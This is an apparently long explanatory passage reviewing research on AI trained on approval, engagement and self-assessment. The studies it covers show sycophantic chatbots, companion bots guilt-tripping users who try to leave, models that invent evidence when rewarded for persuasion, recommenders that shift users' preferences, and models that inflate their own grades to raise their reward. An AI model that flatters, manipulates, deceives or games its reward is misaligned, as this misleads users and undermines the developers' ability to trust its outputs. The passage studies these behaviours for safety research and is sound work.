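The measure of willingness to repair combines three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, it was about 10% lower among participants who talked to the approving AI, at roughly 4.4 compared with 4.9. On average, these participants were still more willing than not to make amends.

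The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the situation than they could have learned from a few paragraphs. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply made a detectable difference to participants' judgement of the conflict, although they trusted the same words less when they thought an AI had written them. The effects varied little with personality, age or familiarity with AI, so they were not limited to a few gullible people.

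All of these results are participants' answers to questions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters written after the disapproving reply contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after the approving one.

### When the better-rated reply is the worse one

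People rated higher, trusted more and wanted to come back to the same replies that made them more certain and less willing to make amends. A reward model fitted to these ratings would learn to score replies that endorse the user above replies that criticise them. If the aim is to keep people willing to make amends, training on that reward would work against it.

Suppose a policy endorses the user's conduct with probability $p$ and criticises it otherwise. With the averages from the live chat, the covariance between rated quality and willingness to repair across its replies is

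$$p(1-p) \times 0.46 \times (-0.49)$$

This is negative whenever the policy gives both kinds of reply. Optimisation helped at first in the earlier business-plan example, but here it would do harm from the first step. A stronger KL penalty could only reduce that harm.

But the calculation compares two extremes. A real assistant can also ask questions, describe how the other person may see things, or say which part of the user's conduct was reasonable. The experiments had no neutral AI because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI lowering people's confidence rather than the approving one raising it.

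For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral AI by having a second pass of the model remove affirming language from its replies. In a study with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants no more inclined to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than one with the neutral AI. The study in *Science* used different measures, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that affirmation has a smaller effect when it is compared with neutral replies instead of condemning ones.

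Developers also need to know how people rate an AI that is more or less sycophantic than the ordinary product. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no added instructions, two others were told to flatter the user mildly or strongly, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user gave a reason to change it. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

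About 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had drafted. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two flattering versions got no better ratings than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a small advantage for flattery could easily have gone unnoticed.

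If that pattern holds, training this model on ratings would do more to keep it from becoming candid than to make it more flattering. Harm to users was harder to find, because the versions did not differ detectably in the quality of the final emails or in how many people changed their opinions. So people can prefer the less accurate assistant without doing worse at the task, at least when the task is writing a complaint about headphones or noisy neighbours.

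### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation with an AI may matter little to someone who then talks to a friend, so Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied repeated use. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the person might be acting unwisely, so agreement could do harm.

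At the end, users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers think the AI set a new standard of comparison. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points, but among users of the sycophantic AI this gap had shrunk to 0.13. The gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for personal advice and their inclination to ask the AI had also narrowed.

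The drop in satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance. They found no clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups on three of their four main outcomes: how well participants felt understood by other people, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they rated themselves against the average person. Participants' mood did not suffer. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow over a year or fade as the novelty wore off.

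During those weeks, the sycophantic AI got better reviews. Its users felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and felt increasingly understood, even though the AI kept no memory between conversations. A developer watching the ratings after each session would have seen only these positive results and missed users' lower satisfaction with other people, which ratings of replies don't measure.

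In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

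Developers who train on approval have to choose what to ask people. They could ask "Which do you want to keep talking to?" or "Which gave more useful advice?", and in this experiment only answers to the first clearly favoured flattery.

### Does it help to warn people?

If people misjudge the AI because they don't know that it flatters, a warning might correct both their judgement and their ratings. Legislators have proposed such warnings, particularly for minors. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the same approving version of GPT-4o. One group saw no banner above the chat, one saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, one saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one saw that warning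 with an added statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings about agreement lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and the wish to return by 0.15 and 0.11, all below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect. Neither warning clearly changed people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) or their willingness to repair the conflict (+0.06 and −0.01). The researchers conclude that labels change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them, so warnings may give a false sense of protection.

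The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by almost as much as they lowered confidence in the AI's competence (−0.11), though only the drop in confidence was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The margin of error for belief in being right extends just past that, so the warnings may have helped a little, but the experiment rules out a large benefit.

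The warnings would also do little to repair an approval signal. The stronger one lowered the rated quality of the replies by 0.14 standard deviations. In the live chat of the *Science* study, approving replies had been rated about a third of a standard deviation higher in quality, judging by the spread of the answers, so more than half of that advantage would remain. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood, and that feeling may account for most of flattery's effect.

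### Users who notice

All these experiments measure sycophancy by what the AI wrote or what the researchers instructed it to do. Users may not see the same behaviour as sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) complain in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* that research has neglected users' own experience, and Naveed and Fain make a similar point about benchmarks.

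Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, written in the second half of 2025. Many users had become good at spotting flattery. Some recognised it from stock openings that called every question brilliant. Others asked the same question in two ways and saw the answer change, compared ChatGPT with other models, or presented their own work as somebody else's. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

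Some users rewrote their instructions, for example by giving the AI a more critical persona. Noshin and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people responded by relying on AI less, and experiments in which flattery from a very friendly AI reduced trust because it seemed insincere. So the preference for agreement has limits.

We can't tell from the forum how common such users are. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, and people who never notice it have no reason to write about it. Participants in the *Science* experiments seem to have rarely noticed it. Cheng and colleagues report in the earlier version that, in comments written afterwards, participants described the approving AI as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one (7% and 8% of cases). Few people mentioned objectivity at all, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't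 suggest that participants noticed the flattery.

Noticing a problem also helps the user more than it corrects the reward signal. Someone who writes a stricter instruction gets better replies but may never press thumbs-down. Someone who leaves in disgust stops rating, so the remaining ratings come from people who minded less. Approval then rises, and a developer could mistake this for an improvement.

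### Who decides what is good for a user?

Calling these effects harmful assumes, as the researchers do, that willingness to apologise is good and greater certainty is bad. They had some basis for this in the imagined conflicts, because forum readers had found the person at fault. In the live chat, nobody had judged the participants, and the researchers had selected ambiguous disputes where reasonable arguments could support either side. Some participants presumably owed nobody an apology, and for them the disapproving AI gave the worse advice.

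This partly supports the charge of paternalism. A developer that gives low scores to replies users like, because it thinks users should apologise more, is replacing their idea of good conduct with its own. That idea may also not be shared elsewhere, since the human verdicts came mostly from Reddit and the participants were Americans.

Answering the charge doesn't require a theory of how people should live. The approving AI took the participant's side because it was instructed to, whatever the participant had done. Participants became more certain without any new evidence that they were right, which is a fault in the advice even when they were right. The disapproving AI's advice had the same fault, because it made others less certain without new evidence that they were wrong. People who ask for an outside opinion want it to depend on the facts of their case. Naveed and Fain cite an international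 survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. On this view, a developer who corrects for flattery is applying the users' own standard to the assistant.

Not everyone who describes a problem wants an opinion on it, though. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirmation from ChatGPT and valued it, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely would be a mistake. Part of the answer is that an AI can comfort people without endorsing what they did. In the *Science* live chat, both versions of the AI were told to acknowledge people's feelings, but only one told them that they had done right. But Naveed and Fain's objective AI was also told to be respectful, and people still found it less respectful. Some users seem to experience disagreement itself as disrespect, and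 no choice of tone will prevent that entirely.

The rough test given earlier was whether people would still approve after learning how their approval was obtained. Applying it is a way to respect users without taking every rating at face value. The *Science* researchers could have applied it but didn't, since participants rated the AI before learning that its stance had been assigned. The warning labels came closer to this test, and most of the approval remained despite them. But a banner that an AI "may" agree too readily is much vaguer than the truth, which was that this AI had been instructed to take the participant's side.

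Suppose the founder did know that the assistant would encourage any plan, and asked for encouragement anyway before a hard week. They would not be deceived, and their approval would pass the test. Whether the encouragement was good for them would then depend on what makes a life go well, which can't be determined from ratings.

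## What goes wrong when the reward is attention or continued use?

Users are asked for an opinion when they rate a reply, but not when they click, spend time on a product or return to it. A developer who trains on these behaviours has to infer what people want from what they do, assuming that they watch what they want to watch and return to what they like. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, as opposed to stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

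Suppose the founder spends three hours one night discussing the business plan with the assistant. The usage log is the same whether they were getting useful work done or had meant to go to bed after twenty minutes.

### Carrying on after wanting to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. In the paper's model, the platform aims only to make its users happy, not to earn advertising revenue. It can still make them worse off because it observes only what they do.

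Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self, "system 1", and a considered self, "system 2". Items such as posts or videos arrive one at a time. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability $p$, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user carries on without thinking. If not, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of $\overline v$ from each item until it loses interest, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. For every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

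A session therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the user gains $\overline v - W$ on each. After that, system 1 alone keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, at a loss of $W$ each. The expected session length $T$ and the expected value to the user $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\overline v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

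If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative, system 2 never opens the app and both figures are zero. With $\overline v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

A platform that adjusted its content to lengthen sessions would move down this table and see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. It could also have reached ten items per session by making the content interesting for longer. With $q = 0.9$ and no moreishness, sessions last ten items and are worth 10 to the user instead of nothing. The platform can't tell from session length which of the two it has done.

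Moreish content can also be better content. If $\overline v$ rises with moreishness as $2 + p$, the user's value climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at $p = 0.55$, where sessions last 6.2 items. It then falls, reaching zero near $p = 0.90$, where sessions last 14.5 items. As with the replies to the business plan, some optimisation helps the user and more does harm, but the measure being optimised keeps rising throughout.

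The model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. That seems right for someone who wishes they had gone to bed, but less so for someone who feels guilty about harmless fun. The model also assumes that users can predict how a visit will go, which is why they quit at $p = 0.9$. Users who underestimate how long they will stay would keep opening the app even when visits leave them worse off, and the platform would get no warning. If the assumption holds, return visits are better evidence of what users want than minutes spent, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. Return visits lose that advantage once opening the app has become a habit.

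### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's feed departed from what users wanted by asking 806 American users about individual tweets in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, retweet or linger. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

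Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking increased use while selecting political tweets that people wanted less. Readers of the ranked tweets felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

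Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side was about as common as in Twitter's feed. Asking people what they want removes some of the faults of an engagement signal, but it can give them a feed that mostly agrees with them.

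The audit covers only Twitter, during one period before it became X, and only the top of each feed. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the ranking influences whom people follow.

### Training models to win an audience

A feed can only select from existing posts, but a language model can write new ones to suit its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to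 predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed both models to stay truthful.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for claims that misrepresented the product or spread disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies.

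| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
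| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. Its election figures also come from two different models. The rows above pair each gain with the change in deception from the same training.

El and Zou describe a trade-off in which models become more successful but less aligned. The table only partly supports this. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose by 40%, but that is from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, and sales barely increased. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. The clearest support comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements for both audiences, although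 whether that is harmful is partly a political judgement.

The comparison with the untrained model also can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training on the model's own texts. "Engagement" here is a choice between two posts, which is closer to an approval signal than to clicks or time spent. Human participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish false claims.

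Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a larger effect in a different setting. A small model (4 billion parameters) played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and another model played a juror. The prosecutor's reward was how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. Against a juror who began sceptical, the prosecutor raised the juror's estimated probability of guilt by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

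This study helps explain how rewards for persuasion or popularity produce deception, though it does not replicate El and Zou, because it rewarded persuasion rather than popularity and no rival was competing for the audience. Misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so was logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The trained models also became worse at recognising invented claims as false, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate lying.

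### Keeping people in conversation

The Chai experiments by Irvine and colleagues (2023) are an early example of choosing chatbot replies to keep users talking. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that usage-based pricing and retention targets still reward continued use, even when less would be better for the user. Developers can see signs of engagement in every session, but benefits such as reduced regret may take weeks to appear and developers rarely measure them. The paper does not measure how strongly companies act on these incentives.

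How a chatbot keeps people matters as much as how long they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines messages that companion chatbots send when users try to leave, such as "I exist solely for you". A user may stay because the conversation is worth having, but may also stay out of guilt, or get angry and send several more messages to complain. A reward based on message count would increase with each complaint.

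*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages, in moderate agreement with human labels, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Chatbots claimed to be sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and these claims were also more common in longer conversations.

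These associations do not show that romance or claims of sentience kept people talking, since people who were already absorbed may have steered the conversation that way. The sample consists of people who report harm, so the findings can't be generalised to typical users. It is also unclear from the logs whether anyone had trained the chatbots for retention. But a reward model fitted to conversation length on data like these would probably score declarations of love highly, so training for retention could encourage them.

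The evidence against training chatbots for retention is still indirect. Moore and colleagues found harm from chatbots whose training signal is unknown, while the Chai experiments trained for retention but did not measure harm. A company that relied on its usage figures would be unlikely to find the missing evidence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, argues that manipulation works through engagement and acceptance, so a manipulative system can score well on those measures.

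### Changing what people want

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed and the system has found ways to exploit them. It could also change the tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent a person at time $t$ by a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_{\theta}$, and the system's actions can affect which state comes next. A recommender trained on clicks over a long period roughly maximises

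$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the system's action and $H$ the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. The important part is the subscript $\theta_t$. Whoever the person has become by time $t$ supplies that step's reward.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for $n$ steps earns

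$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

Converting Bob loses over one step, breaks even over two, and is the best policy from three steps onwards. The system can learn to do this without any concept of Bob's beliefs, because it only has to learn that a certain sequence of videos leads to more clicks later. Hibbard admitted the same fault in his own plan, and here a recommender can produce it with videos alone.

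Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible states and cannot return from the second. They show that a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the average reward afterwards is higher than any it could get without changing them.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that counts only the next click will recommend clickbait, even though users trust it less afterwards. A system that also counts later visits may not. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

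These results concern incentives in constructed examples. It is less clear whether deployed systems have changed people much. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side. This is evidence against a large, quick effect on political attitudes, but it doesn't rule out slower changes, changes in what people like to watch, or effects on what everyone else posts.

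### Earlier and later preferences

If a system can change people's preferences, its designers have to decide which preferences it should serve. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order a burger. The assistant has to either override what she wants now or break the commitment she asked it to keep.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a fault in each. One rule is to serve a person's original preferences. This protects Bob if the system starts interacting with him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it starts afterwards, it will keep him one by pulling him back whenever he begins to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves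 his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Serving people's final preferences protects them even less, because it counts only the preferences they have after the system has changed them. Designers could instead use the preferences someone would have had without the system, but then the system would not help people improve on those preferences. Designers could also declare one set of preferences correct, but they would have to justify that choice.

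The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this permits only inaction. The same numbers could describe piano lessons, which a beginner hates and later comes to love, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would think the lessons worthwhile, but the rule forbids them too. As Carroll and colleagues observe, the mathematics is the same in both cases, so a judgement about which changes are good has to come from outside it.

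One rough test is whether people would still approve after learning how a system won their approval, but it helps less here. The converted Bob might learn exactly how the recommender changed him and be grateful that it opened his eyes. Doing nothing is not neutral either, because friends, advertising and other influences would still shape Bob's and Alice's preferences.

### When use is a good guide

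Platforms still have practical reasons to rely on engagement. Every visit produces data at almost no cost, whereas few users answer surveys or press a button to reject a recommendation. Engagement can also reflect how satisfied users are. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions mean happier users when users don't act on impulse and the platform is improving its content. Even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

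Engagement is most reliable as a reward when people use a product deliberately, can soon tell whether it worked, and have tastes that the product can't easily change. A programmer who returns to a coding assistant because its code runs gives useful evidence that the assistant helps. Return visits can still mislead, because a founder who understands the flaw in their plan after one good answer may have no reason to come back.

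The defence is weakest for late-night feeds and companion chatbots, where impulse matters more and long use gives a system more chances to shape what people want. Developers can still use engagement data in these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of additional data can help a platform learn which kind of content it is serving, and Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they want. Both approaches require developers to survey at least some users, and to repeat the survey as the content changes.

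## What happens when a system can act on the signal itself?

A thumbs-up reaches a developer through the person who reacts, the button they press and the log that records the press. A system that can influence any of these can raise its reward without doing what the reward stands for. This is called wireheading, after the wires used in experiments on rats. Evidence from brains complicates the usual story that those rats gave up everything else for pleasure.

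### Wanting and liking

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres that compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards like food. The experiment comes from a 1954 paper by Olds and Milner, whose title refers only to "positive reinforcement" from stimulating the septal area and other regions of the rat brain. Reinforcement is a change in behaviour, in which an animal does something more often when a certain result follows. The word "pleasure" adds a claim about how the rats felt.

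The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separate "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. *On the physiology of jouissance*, a paper linking neuroscience and psychoanalysis, describes how researchers measure the two separately in rats. They judge liking by the faces a rat makes when it tastes something, and wanting by how hard it will work to get it. When experimenters interfered with dopamine, a chemical messenger central to wanting, rats reacted to the taste of sugar as before. In people, raising dopamine activity is not enough to produce pleasure.

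According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, liking depends on a network of small "hedonic hotspots" that is easily disrupted, while wanting depends on a large and robust dopamine system. The review suggests that this may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's conclusion that liking "is not dependent on dopamine". *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, need not be pleasant or conscious.

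A strong drive to repeat something does not prove that it feels good. A rat that keeps pressing a lever may enjoy the stimulation, crave it, or both. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* maps sites in these regions of the rodent brain where activity can raise or lower signs of liking, or change wanting instead, so the electrode's position matters too. This doesn't show that the rats of 1954 felt no pleasure, and a rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels.

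Engagement signals have the same weakness as lever presses. If the founder keeps returning to the assistant late at night, the usage log shows that they are drawn to it but gives little evidence that they enjoy it. Bostrom's imagined AI, which puts electrodes in people's brains to make them happy, could make a similar mistake. If it judged its success by whether people came back for more stimulation, it might make everyone crave stimulation without making them happy.

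### Reward and happiness in learning machines

Reward and happiness also come apart in the mathematics of learning. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at a given step as

$$H = r + \gamma \hat V(h') - \hat V(h)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, and $\hat V$ is its estimate of the total reward still to come, given its history before the step ($h$) or after it ($h'$). The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. On this definition, happiness is how much better things have turned out than the agent expected. Many learning algorithms use the same quantity, called the temporal difference error, to correct their estimates.

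One of their examples has two rooms. In the first, the agent can stay and receive nothing, or move to the second for a reward of −1 and then receive 2 at every step for ever. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second room is worth $2 + 1 + 0.5 + \dots = 4$, and the first is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. An agent that knows these values has a happiness of $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 0$ when it moves and $2 + 0.5 \times 4 - 4 = 0$ at every later step, so its happiness stays at zero even though it collects the most reward possible. An agent that expected nothing from either room would have a happiness of −1 when it moved and +2 on its first step in the second room, and its happiness would then shrink towards zero as it learned what to expect.

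Daswani and Leike prove in general that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. They also point out that adding 5 to every reward leaves the agent with the same problem to solve. If reward were happiness, this change would make the agent much happier without altering anything that matters to its choices.

More reward can come with unhappiness. In another example, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives increasing pleasure but damages quality of life later. Each morning's pleasure is evidence that she is getting the drug rather than the placebo, so it is bad news about her future. The definition also allows a form of wireheading, in which an agent fixes its expectations below the worst possible outcome. The agent would then be pleasantly surprised at every step, but would have no sensible way to choose between actions.

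The human data do not clearly support this proposed definition. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone experiment in which more than 18,000 people chose between gambles and sure rewards and periodically rated their happiness. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, against 0.59 for a model that added up rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero, which made the two models' predictions similar.

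The paper also stipulates that reward corresponds to pleasure, and it sets aside whether an agent experiences anything. This makes formulas easier to compare, but it is not evidence that a machine's reward gives it pleasure. In RLHF, the model typically never receives the reward as an input. Someone who thinks AI systems might have feelings needs some other reason to think so, and a system that wireheads does not necessarily enjoy it.

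### A model that marks its own work

Developers increasingly use models to evaluate models, and sometimes a model's judgement of its own output feeds back into its training. Africa and Ting tested what happens when that judgement becomes the reward. They first prove a short lemma about an agent that can tamper with its reward, where rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose tampering always earns 1, remains available whatever happens, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Then the value of tampering now exceeds that of working now by at least

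$$1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

If honest work earns at most 0.8, tampering immediately gains the agent at least 0.2 more. It doesn't reduce later reward, because an agent that tampers at every step always collects the maximum. The lemma assumes that nobody stops the tampering, but real developers might notice and stop it, which would reduce the agent's later reward. The lemma also describes the best policy for getting reward, which training may not find.

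Africa and Ting compared three conditions using two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of the answer |
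| Honest | Yes | An external measure of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest condition separates the effect of a model grading itself from the effect of rewarding it according to that grade. When Llama summarised articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Accuracy here is a score for overlap with a reference summary, not the proportion of summaries that were correct.

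Much of the inflated grading did not depend on the reward. In summarisation, models in the Selfgrade condition graded themselves about 0.92 above their accuracy, but models in the Honest condition, which gained nothing by it, still graded themselves about 0.55 too high. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. On film reviews, where there is a clear right answer, the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20, and the Honest models barely inflated their grades or graded themselves too low. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks make inflation more attractive because honest work on them has a lower expected reward.

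Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting think this suggests that a capable model may treat good work and good grades as two sources of reward to add together. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and that 500 rounds of training did not destroy the ability. In the Selfgrade condition, whether a sum was right could affect the reward only through the grade the model gave itself.

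The experiment shows that a developer should not let a model's grade of its own answer set its reward. This is a modest result from two small models that could tamper only by writing down a higher grade. Africa and Ting warn, without having tested it, that removing the link between grade and reward may not be enough for models that understand their situation, since a good self-assessment could also influence whether people trust or deploy them.

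### Does reward become the goal?

A habit is enough to explain these results, as with the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot, so Llama need not have wanted high grades. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems would pursue reward for its own sake.

The reward-maximising agents that worried Hutter and Dewey would tamper with their reward as soon as they saw how. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, expects that many trained agents will instead come to want the conspicuous things that usually immediately preceded a reward, and that they may never want the reward itself.

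Byrnes gives the example of a robot that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. A wire behind the wall carries the signal. The robot may understand the wiring, but when it considers breaking into the wall and shorting the wire, it scores that plan using estimates it learned from button presses. The plan involves no button press, so it scores low. If the robot ever did short the wire, it would get the reward, its estimates would change, and it would seek out wires from then on. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug, which many people avoid because they know how good it would feel.

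Critics of this view reply that a slightly more intelligent robot might want the current in the wire rather than the press of the button. The two always occurred together during training, so the rewards are consistent with a desire for either. Yudkowsky made the same point about smiles: a learner trained only on photographs of them cannot tell whether a drawing counts. What the robot ends up wanting then depends on its built-in tendencies, whether it ever tries the wire, and how it evaluates plans. A robot that scored each plan by explicitly predicting its reward would choose the wire without having tried it.

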